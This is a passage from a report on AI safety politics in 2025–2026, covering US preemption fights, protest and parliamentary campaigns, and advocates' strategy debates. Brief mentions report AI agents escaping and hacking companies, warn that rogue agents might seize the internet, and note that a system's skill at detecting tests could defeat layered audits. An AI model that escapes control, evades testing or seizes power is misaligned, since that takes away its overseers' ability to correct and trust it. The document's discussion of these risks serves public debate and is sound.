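The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026. The administration joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April, its first move in court according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. The Justice Department (2026) argued that such laws "force AI models to produce false results". It also objected to Colorado's exemption for algorithms meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

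No judge ruled on these arguments, because both sides asked for a pause while legislators considered replacing the law. When the replacement passed in May, EPIC complained that it removed many important safety and testing requirements. The suit may have hurried the legislators, but they already had doubts about the original law, so federal pressure was only part of the reason for the change.

xAI fared worse in the next case. On July 27 it sued over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Justice Department sided with the company in August. On September 4 the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after it passed to sue. The judge found that the balance "weighs heavily in favor of the state", according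 to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI appealed the same day. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the merits, so the ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

Agencies moved slowly. Commerce's list was due on March 11 but had still not appeared in May, according to the law firm Jenner & Block (2026). This also delayed the disclosure standard, because the communications commission's 90 days began only once Commerce published. The FTC did not propose its policy statement until July 1, when it argued that federal law impliedly preempts a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. Colorado had already repealed the law by then, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to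 preempt state law at all.

The threats did not stop other states either. New York's governor signed the final text of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and in July Illinois enacted a law that requires yearly audits. Neither the Colorado nor the Minnesota case concerned a law on frontier AI safety.

### The bills of 2026

Only Congress could settle the matter, and in 2026 supporters of preemption began to offer something in return for overriding state laws. The White House's legislative framework of March 20 offered little, since it asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and given the US institute a basis in statute, in exchange for overriding many state laws on AI developers for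 three years. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thought these could include the three state laws on frontier developers.

This offer was harder for safety advocates to refuse than the moratorium. A federal law would apply in every state, and it could correct faults that the state laws share, such as a definition of safety incidents that did not cover the escape of OpenAI's agents that summer. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI judged the draft the best federal framework on frontier safety yet proposed, but harmful overall because it would override so many state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed it, arguing that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", as ArcaMax reported.

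Industry, civil society and labour groups each opposed parts of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act. It would have stopped states from putting new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not have affected state rules on protecting minors, general consumer matters or businesses that use AI.

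It was narrower for most people but not for those worried about catastrophe, since California, New York and Illinois mostly require frameworks, audits and incident reports. The exemptions also covered much of what parents and attorneys general had fought for in 2025. Cruz had tried to split the coalition this way and failed when Blackburn backed out. In 2026 safety groups had to do more of the arguing themselves, some of it privately. A lobbyist for the Alliance for Secure AI writes in Fortune (2026) of a year spent working directly with lawmakers and staff on these bills. Not all advocacy groups objected, and the Alliance for a Better Future called the FRONTIER Act "a serious step forward".

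Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that many Democrats considered the FRONTIER Act unacceptable because of preemption, and that party leaders resented Trahan for bypassing them. Some feared that Republicans would push a bill through between the election and the start of the new Congress. Cantwell, who had helped remove the moratorium, published a framework that did not mention preemption. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had supported Cruz's compromise, replied that there could be no deal unless she got "serious about preemption".

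On November 19, about two weeks after the midterms, Trahan published a revised version with what she called "floor preemption", meaning the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act also leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Eighteen months earlier, the House had voted for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation without setting any federal rules.

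Democrats' prospects of winning the House, and then their victory, probably explain more of that shift than any safety lobbying, because Trahan needed support from colleagues who had rejected the earlier version. The shift has also somewhat reduced Republican support. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, and only one Republican backs the SAFE AI Act. None of the three bills had passed by early December 2026. If one does, someone will have to decide which state laws are "more protective", which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists as an open question. Without a statute, the Justice Department can continue to sue states under existing laws.

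## What protest and public campaigns achieved

The coalition that defeated the moratorium on state AI laws mostly wanted to protect children or the powers of the states. Groups mainly worried about catastrophe have run their own pressure campaigns, with less money and far fewer members. Their results are easy to overstate, because a campaign can get press attention or collect signatures without changing any decision by a government or company. The table separates press attention and signatures from changed decisions for the main campaigns up to December 2026.

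| Campaign | Attention | Stated support | Changed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's protests, from May 2023 | Little until September 2026, then wide coverage in Britain | Tens of thousands of British sign-ups in September 2026 | None documented |
| Stop AI's blockades, from 2024 | National headlines | None measured | None at OpenAI |
| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | Some press and online coverage | A handful of strikers | None documented |
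| Statement against superintelligence, October 2025 | Wide coverage | More than 100,000 signatures within three weeks | No ban |
| ControlAI's British campaign, from December 2024 | National coverage of one amendment | 125 parliamentarians by May 2026 | Debates and a proposed amendment, but no law |

### PauseAI

*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and named it after that spring's pause letter. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, has since become PauseAI's largest funder. PauseAI wants a halt to the most advanced AI development and forbids its volunteers to break the law.

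For most of Pause AI's history, few people came to its protests. Two people attended the first one in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). They were the organiser and Joseph Miller, who now directs the British branch. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate American organisation, said turnout was low because people who understand AI safety, in her experience, "tend to not like protesting", Transformer reported.

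British interest jumped in September 2026. Tens of thousands of people signed up within days, after reports of AI agents hacking companies and a much-publicised warning from Jacob Coxon that AI researchers earnestly believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. About 1,000 people came to a PauseAI rally on November 21 (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). Events caused this surge, and PauseAI's three years of small protests mainly gave frightened people an organisation to join. On the day that PauseAI demonstrated outside Downing Street, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, said that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of developing AI, but she did not mention the protesters.

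Turnout elsewhere stayed low. Two days after the Downing Street protest, about two dozen people joined a "Stop the AI Race" rally outside a technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

In August 2025, PauseAI's British branch also published a letter in which 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing a model without properly reporting its safety tests. Google is not known to have changed its practice in response. Still, the letter is an example of how insider and outsider strategies can fit together, since officials had obtained the promise privately and campaigners then used it to embarrass the company.

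### Blockades and hunger strikes

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted PauseAI to practise civil disobedience. Elmore expelled them, and they founded Stop AI in 2024. On Saturday, February 22, 2025, its members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police offered to let them continue on the public pavement a few feet away, but the protesters refused. A jury convicted one of them, retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, of four offences.

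Kaufmyn began a jail term on August 14, 2026. International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reports it as seven days and Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) as 14. Both call her the first person jailed over an anti-AI protest, but the county jail had held Reichstadter in December 2025 for allegedly defying an order to stay away from OpenAI. Kaufmyn was probably the first to serve a sentence.

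Stop AI was good at getting attention. In November 2025 a member of its legal defence team served a subpoena on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. But a locked door on a Saturday barely disrupts a company, so the blockades could only work by persuading other people. The headlines were about the age of the woman going to jail, and OpenAI carried on as before.

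The hunger strikers of September 2025 also targeted companies. Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's headquarters, and Michael Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Trazzi, who took Gandhi as a model, told Transformer that one-day protests put no pressure on a company, and that protesters create pressure by returning every day and "actually being annoying". But Gandhi's fasts worked on governments that feared how his millions of followers would react, and the AI strikers had hardly any followers.

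Neither company stopped developing models. Anthropic paused general releases fourteen months later, after a year of hacking incidents, but no evidence links the pause to the man who protested outside its door.

### The statement against superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The 2023 pause letter had asked for only a six-month pause.

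The signatories were politically broader than those of 2023. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, who had been President Obama's national security adviser, and Yoshua Bengio, who had also signed the pause letter. By November 10 more than 100,000 people had added their names. Signing takes little effort, though, and no government is known to have enacted a ban. The statement has mainly been useful for showing that support for a ban is not confined to one party.

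### ControlAI's signatures in parliament

ControlAI asks politicians to put their names to a public statement. The statement cites warnings about extinction from AI, says that superintelligent systems would "compromise national and global security", and asks the British government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists a former AI minister, Viscount Camrose, and a former defence secretary, Lord Browne, among the supporters.

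The fullest account of the campaign is an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum co-written by lgonza. The assessment discloses that its authors belong to a group ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI was allowed to comment on a draft. ControlAI began approaching politicians in December 2024 with no contacts in parliament. By May 5, 2026 it had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures.

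About three employees did this work and held more than 160 meetings. Roughly 48.5 per cent of the politicians who did not already support the cause signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so several dozen people probably signed without a meeting. ControlAI also runs a website that helps the public write to politicians, and its British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails. Those emails produced an estimated five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The most successful campaign by an outside group therefore got most of its signatures from private briefings, an insider method.

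The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. These are the most useful comparisons:

| Campaign | Who signed | Time | Staff on parliamentary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 MPs, about 46 peers and 32 devolved legislators | 16 months | About 3 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 3 to 5 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5½ years | 1 to 2 |
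| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3½ years | 10 to 20 |

lgonza and the co-author conclude that ControlAI's campaign was among the fastest and cheapest they found. That is less clear if one counts only MPs, who decide whether a bill passes. ControlAI won over about 35 MPs a year, the same as Zero Hour and well behind the other two. In its favour, it started with a subject that few politicians had heard of, whereas the People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and a majority of the public behind it. The Big Ask also wanted only a signature on an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that commits nobody to much.

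ControlAI's campaign probably caused nearly all of its 125 signatures from legislators. Before it started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on AI and extinction. The campaign has had much less effect on decisions. The House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by May.

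The government has not changed its position. *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* (Digital Watch) reports that ministers were still saying existing rules were sufficient when the number of signatories passed 100. Fortune (2026) still reported "more than 125" supporters at the end of July, which suggests that growth had slowed.

ControlAI mostly meets backbenchers, and ministers meet the AI industry far more often. Transparency records for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025 show at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the science and technology department, Google and its DeepMind laboratory had 37 meetings on AI, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups combined. Frequent meetings do not prove undue influence.

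### What research on protest shows

In a 2025 report on the AI safety movement, Social Change Lab, a research group that studies social movements, judged most advocacy to be "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy" (quoted in Transformer). The group argued that social movements may suit AI particularly well because the technology is changing quickly and unpredictably, and that they could press companies and politicians to be as cautious as the public wants. This argument is about what movements could do and does not measure the effect of any AI protest. Social Change Lab has since sought funding for an experiment on which messages about AI risk mobilise people.

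Most of the direct evidence on tactics comes from causes other than AI safety. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from Britain. The researchers gathered every mainstream news article about a disruptive environmental protest over the two years to October 2025. They drew 100 at random, with widely read articles more likely to be chosen, and showed them to a fairly representative sample of adults. Reading the coverage had mixed but mostly positive effects on attitudes to the environment. The design is realistic because most people encounter such protests only in the news.

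Research on animal rights protests is less encouraging. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive protests may, in the short term, worsen attitudes towards animals and reduce support for changing how people treat them. The group's later work suggests that this backlash does not last.

These findings apply only loosely to AI. Most Britons had an opinion on the environment long before environmental protesters began blocking roads, so they could dislike the protesters without changing their view of the cause. Fewer people have a settled view of superintelligence, so first impressions of the protesters may have more influence on public opinion of the cause.

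### Would a radical flank help?

The radical flank effect is the help or harm that a movement's most confrontational members bring to its moderates. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote Social Change Lab's report, told Transformer that a radical group can help everyone working on an issue by making it more prominent, or it can tarnish the whole movement, particularly if people turn violent.

Rogers's example of the helpful kind is Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the tactic, and the group said it had failed. But according to Social Change Lab's research, the roadblocks greatly raised the profile of home insulation. More moderate groups working on the issue then gained ground, and the government changed its policy.

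Part of this fits AI. The moderates have demands ready that a legislature could adopt, such as independent audits and incident reports, so they could benefit if radicals drew public attention to the issue. The rest fits poorly, because Insulate Britain delayed thousands of drivers, which ministers could not ignore, while Stop AI inconvenienced one company's security guards. No legislator behind the Californian, New York or Illinois laws is known to have cited a blockade. The sponsor in the Illinois House pointed to recent events instead. Such events have drawn attention to AI, as the roadblocks did to insulation, but with less resentment towards campaigners.

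The effect also depends on people telling radicals and moderates apart. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names and overlapping histories, and reporters have repeatedly had to explain the difference, usually after an incident.

### Threats and violence

The worst episodes began in November 2025, when Kirchner allegedly assaulted another leader of Stop AI during a dispute, in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence, and then disappeared. On November 21, OpenAI told employees to shelter in place after callers warned the police that he was threatening to go to its offices and "murder people". Members of Stop AI had themselves alerted the police and the AI companies. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

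On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). In July, the court scheduled a preliminary hearing and more became known about his mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

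Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum over about two years, including "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." According to KRDO, he had also talked with the hosts of a podcast about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing the head of UnitedHealthcare.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of these groups, told Goldman that nobody should be surprised when people act on constant predictions of extinction, even if the people making them never call for violence. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* had made a similar case after Kirchner's disappearance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "the often incendiary rhetoric" about AI.

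The campaigners condemned the attack at once. PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the suspect had held no role in the group and attended none of its events, and that moderators had warned him over one ambiguous message. It argued that without organised, peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI likewise told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, partly agreed. He warned against conflating groups that want regulation with those that want to destroy technology, and thought that ignoring people's concerns could feed extremism.

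Both arguments are plausible, and two cases are too few to decide between them. The restraining effect does have limits. Moreno-Gama asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When told firmly that it would, he stopped posting there. The rule protected the forum but doesn't seem to have changed his mind.

So far the political damage looks small. Illinois lawmakers passed their audit law almost unanimously in the months after the attack, with OpenAI's support. The lost time and harm to reputation were more visible. Elmore was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and spent the trip answering questions about a man she had never worked with. The political damage could be greater than it looks, because public records would not show whether officials had become warier of meeting safety groups.

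### Polarisation and other people's grievances

Many insiders worry that mass campaigning will turn AI safety into one party's cause, as happened to climate change in the United States. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, who once worked in environmental policy, told Transformer that the movement must avoid that outcome "at all costs", and that PauseAI US therefore uses bipartisan messages.

There are already signs of a partisan divide over AI protests. After protests in September 2026 in San Francisco, at OpenAI's office in Bellevue and in Poland, the conservative site Legal Insurrection published *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), which treated them as fake. On the other side, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the anti-AI group QuitGPT organised a protest that August in which more than 30 students occupied the lobby of OpenAI's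 Washington building, until police arrested 13 of them. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that some signs read "OpenAI bought my Senator" and that a student organiser spoke of jobs, clean water and the power of billionaires.

Wilkins calls AI an "omni-cause", which raises the second worry, that other grievances will crowd out concern about catastrophe. On December 5, 2026, hundreds of people marched through London to demand controls on AI. The aims in Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* cover copyright, surveillance, misinformation, discrimination and environmental damage, but not human extinction. Volunteers could join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with such groups would "be overwhelmed by passionate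 people" who misunderstand the problem, citing the water use of data centres as an example.

PauseAI welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solution. Rogers thinks experts underrate the public's ability to follow a complicated subject. She also sees the climate movement's variety as a strength, though she doubts that the many groups worried about AI could agree on one goal as climate groups have.

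A broad movement will ask for some things that do little about catastrophic risk, but a broad alliance also defeated the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Such alliances seem better suited to blocking a bad law than to writing a good one, since their members can agree to oppose something without agreeing on why. Broader demands do not guarantee a larger crowd. PauseAI, with its single demand, drew about 1,000 people in November, while the broader march two weeks later drew hundreds.

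### What a fair test would be

The protest groups have had very little to spend compared with the insider groups, which had a decade's start and hundreds of millions of dollars. ControlAI had nine to 15 employees in total during 2025 and early 2026. Social Change Lab raised about $240,000 in a year for its work on AI, climate and animals together, roughly a thousandth of what Coefficient Giving has given to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. A fair test would compare results per dollar, and by that measure 125 parliamentarians for the work of about three people looks good, though Stop AI's results look poor by any measure.

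Successful campaigns have taken different lengths of time. Miller is encouraged by how quickly the British campaign against the slave trade changed public opinion, but its founding committee formed in 1787 and the ban on the trade came two decades later, in 1807. The Big Ask got a climate bill into the government's programme within 18 months and a law passed in three and a half years, helped by 200,000 letter-writers and more than 100 allied organisations. ControlAI has campaigned in Britain for two years without a government bill, which is slow compared with the Big Ask but not by most other standards. Campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years cannot accept the slower timetables, so they have to judge themselves by the fast campaigns.

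The number of signatures is a weak measure of progress. The Conservative Environment Network, a caucus of Conservative MPs, once had more than 130 members and had 49 left after the 2024 election. A better measure is what signatories do when acting is politically risky, such as when it means voting against their own party. A vote by MPs on the emergency shutdown amendment would provide that evidence.

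ControlAI could also run an unusually clean test of its influence, because it briefs politicians one at a time. If it approached them in random order, it could compare the speeches, questions and votes of those already briefed with those of politicians still waiting. This would show whether a meeting changes what a politician does, and it would cost very little. Protest groups cannot randomise marches so easily, but they could name the decision they want before each march, so that they could not later take credit for whatever happened.

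## How advocates revised their strategies after 2024

By early 2025, insiders had seen President Trump end the federal reporting duty on his first day in office, and outsiders had won attention but few decisions. Over the next two years, people in both camps published reassessments of their own work. Most agreed that the methods of 2023 no longer suited the politics, but they drew very different lessons.

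### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied Congress for about two years until it ran out of money in 2025. It relied on access to legislators, but it talked openly about catastrophe and asked for strong laws. Its model bill would have required developers of the most advanced AI to get a licence. It also included independent auditors, security rules for hardware, stricter liability and emergency powers for the government. CAIP's staff did not expect Congress to pass the bill soon. They mainly wanted it ready for legislators to pick up in a crisis.

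CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional staff, about four a week, and got modest results. Three offices accepted its edits to draft bills, one of which widened the powers of a safety office. Representative Tom Kean Jr., a Republican whom CAIP had endorsed, later sent AI companies' chief executives a letter questioning their security promises in language close to CAIP's own survey of candidates, but this did not lead to a law. A former employee who wrote about CAIP's closure admitted that nobody really knew what difference the group had made.

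The same former employee blamed the closure partly on CAIP itself, which had hired too fast, lacked technical expertise and lost two founding members early after disagreements about direction. The former employee also blamed funders, who hold lobbying to a higher standard than research because bad research only wastes money, while bad lobbying can turn an issue partisan. People who knew the funders said CAIP's own failings mattered more, and the former employee came to accept much of this. Both explanations are plausible, since CAIP's mistakes can explain why funders dropped it, and the higher standard helps explain why nobody had started a successor with the same aims by the time the former employee wrote.

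Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, made the general case for more advocacy in a series of essays. He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and thought the ratio should be reversed. In his view, policymakers' main problem is the companies' incentives, which people already understand well enough. An executive who releases a model too early keeps much of the profit and bears little of the damage. He argued that changing this requires a law rather than more research, and that only Congress has the power to impose lasting decisions on companies of this size.

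Green-Lowe also rejected the argument that advocates should wait until they know which rules are best. He put the cost of a strict regime at about $60 million a year for the government and $1 billion a year for the industry. On the other side he set a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing a billion deaths, valuing each life at $1 million:

0.001 × 1,000,000,000 × $1,000,000 = $1 trillion

The result depends on the assumed 0.1 per cent chance, but even if the true chance were a hundred times smaller, the benefit would be $10 billion, enough to cover more than nine years of costs. The assumption that a particular bill would reduce the risk at all is harder to defend. Critics dispute it, fearing that a badly designed law would slow careful companies and help careless ones.

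Green-Lowe advised advocates to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. Biden's executive order could not meet this standard because Congress had no part in it. He also thought the order did too little to justify bypassing Congress. A company could have reported that its model seemed dangerous and then released it anyway, so follow-up laws were needed, and bypassing Congress made those laws harder to pass.

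A commenter on the series replied, reasonably, that Congress had looked unlikely to act soon, that the order made safety testing more visible, and that a company that must report bad results has a strong reason to avoid them. Later events support parts of both positions. The reporting duty ended with Biden's presidency, whereas the Senate vote against the moratorium on state AI laws and the Illinois audit law both had support from both parties. But Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by December 2026, so if insiders had followed Green-Lowe's rule in 2023, they would not have had a federal reporting duty for even a year. The US institute also began without Congress, and it survived.

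### Leicht's case against the old methods

Anton Leicht, writing after the Paris summit of February 2025, was more pessimistic about what advocates could ask for. Leicht attributed the insiders' success in 2023 to politicians knowing that they did not understand AI. By 2025 politicians believed, rightly or wrongly, that they did. They could also look up an expert's past positions, such as their stance on SB 1047. Leicht argued that an adviser with a known side is just another lobbyist, and needs whatever makes politicians listen to lobbyists.

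Leicht considered three such things and found that AI safety had none of them:

- Voters approved of safety rules but did not rank them among their priorities.
- Neither party had adopted the cause. It was "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation", but Democrats did not care about it enough to pass it when they won.
- Both parties sometimes pass measures quietly together, in what political commentators call "Secret Congress". This works only when a measure costs neither side much, and slowing down AI looked expensive.

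Leicht warned against two tempting responses. One was to rename safety "security" and keep the same agenda, which he thought politicians would see through. The other was to take easy wins, such as state bills or alliances with workers worried about their jobs and environmentalists fighting data centres. He expected opponents would then blame the safety movement for every fault in the resulting laws. In a follow-up essay he raised a similar worry, that other interests would capture a mass movement for AI safety.

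The evidence on voters is mixed. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times and Siena poll taken before the 2026 midterms, in which fewer than 0.5 per cent of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue in their choice, as Leicht would have predicted. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), written for the Center for AI Safety, reports another poll that asked how much each issue mattered. In that poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, though more cited government corruption and the cost of living. Many voters had come to care about AI but few put it first, which is still a better position than Leicht described.

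Leicht's advice on state laws has held up poorly. He doubted that state legislation could matter much and suggested that the movement might even distance itself from such bills. The laws in California, New York and Illinois have since become the main binding rules on catastrophic risk for American developers. He also warned that a clear but survivable accident might never happen to change politicians' minds. Several happened in 2026, and groups that had already drafted bills were better able to use those accidents. Leicht was right that a new name needs a changed agenda behind it, since the US institute kept testing models after it was renamed, though with a narrower set of tasks.

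His central claim still looks sound. The moratorium on state AI laws failed because governors, attorneys general and parents opposed it, and safety experts could not have defeated it through their expertise alone.

### The turn to the public and the plan of 2024

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, changed its strategy earlier than most. For most of its history it had worked on the mathematics of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. At the start of 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of that research, because it did not expect the research to succeed in time. It aimed to persuade the major powers to stop frontier AI development worldwide. In September 2025 its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a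 book for general readers.

MIRI's position is consistent. If nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, incident reports and audits don't solve the problem, and an adviser who asks only for those misleads officials about how bad things are. Critics usually object that governments are unlikely to agree to a worldwide halt, and that a group asking only for a halt puts no effort into the smaller measures that could pass.

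The smaller measures also have a weakness. In April 2026 the LessWrong post "Have We Already Lost? Part 1: The Plan in 2024" looked back at a plan that had relied on companies' voluntary commitments. Two months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge to pause. People who had worked on the commitments could answer that the companies' frameworks served as drafts for later laws. But the plan needed companies to stop when they reached a danger threshold, and legislators left out the promise to stop.

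### The defence of unseen work

In July 2026 Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, a co-founder of CeSIA, defended the insider approach, arguing that AI safety groups put too little effort into private work with officials, partly because nobody writes about it. Ségerie had moved from technical research to policy about two years earlier and had at first found such work "alien and slightly distasteful".

Whether advocates should focus on legislators depends largely on the country. Groups such as ControlAI and CAIP did so, which makes sense in Britain, where prime ministers come from parliament and backbenchers can force a government to act. In France, the president is directly elected and appoints the prime minister, and the EU has already made most of the relevant law, so a few executive officials matter far more than a typical member of parliament. Executive officials also matter more at bodies such as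 the G7 and the UN, since there is no world parliament to lobby. If CeSIA had three times the staff, Charbel would still run a campaign like ControlAI's, but with only a third of them.

Charbel also thought outsiders misjudged what officials needed from them. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials more than any open letter had, so advocates could add more by telling officials what to do. Transparency rules and mandatory incident reports were modest requests with a real chance of passing, but groups that asked only for a moratorium neglected them. Charbel added that officials had learned from Mythos to worry about hacking, but not yet about biological weapons or loss of control.

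Charbel thought a technical disagreement lay behind the two strategies. Insiders tend to believe in combining imperfect layers of protection, such as tests, audits, incident reports and liability. Suppose there are five layers and a dangerous system has a one in ten chance of getting past each. If the layers fail independently, the chance that it gets past all five is one in 100,000. If one skill, such as noticing when people are testing it, gets it past all of them, the chance is still about one in ten. Outsiders expect the second case, so they think adding layers achieves little. Charbel agreed that a capable enough system would defeat every layer in the same way, but replied that some layers produce evidence, and that catching an AI system misbehaving could give governments the will to do more.

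The record partly supports Charbel. Incident reporting became law in three states, although the definition of an incident was too narrow to cover the escape of OpenAI's agents. CeSIA's own results are harder to use as evidence. Charbel claimed credit for four specific results that outsiders can check now or will soon be able to: amendments to the Hiroshima process, part of a UNESCO draft on "red lines" for AI, an appearance in a popular French video channel's coverage, and an opinion poll. The last two are public work, so only the first two illustrate Charbel's thesis.

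One commenter, who had already questioned how much credit CeSIA deserved, discussed the risk that insiders become sycophants and might then slow things down. The commenter wanted insiders to say openly what they believe and why, and to earn trust by being right.

### Whether to stop every lab or back one

The argument became bitter in autumn 2026 and centred on Anthropic. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from the company and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called for slower AI development and warned that swarms of rogue agents might seize control of the internet, perhaps within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid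 safety concerns*. Advocates therefore had to decide what to demand of a company whose leader publicly agreed with much of their diagnosis.

In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) set out the case for keeping careful companies in front. He adapted two plans from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Plan A is a worldwide pause, lasting decades if possible. Plan C applies if the world fails to agree on a pause. The leading companies that take the risk seriously would stop together near the brink of superintelligence and use their lead over the nearest careless rival for safety research. A two-month lead, for example, would give them two months of research. They would release their system just before the rival caught up. Alexander admitted that this was dangerous, but could not think of a better plan for that situation.

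According to Alexander, most people in AI safety prepared for Plan C, the fallback, until about 2023 because Plan A, a global pause, seemed hopeless. Alexander thought they were right to put more effort into Plan A after ChatGPT, but that by 2026 many had gone too far and adopted what Alexander called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Its supporters hold that a careful company must stop even if its rivals carry on, and that worried employees should quit. Alexander thought this would give up the fallback plan while barely raising the chance of a global pause.

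Three days later Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK institute, objected that few serious people want a company to stop unconditionally. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, described a better version:

1. A leading company announces that it has stopped research aimed at making its models more capable.
2. It defines the pause itself, to suit its own teams, and invites rivals and governments to help strengthen the definition.
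3. It moves the affected staff to safety research and products, so it keeps them and keeps earning.
4. If others do not follow, it starts training again.

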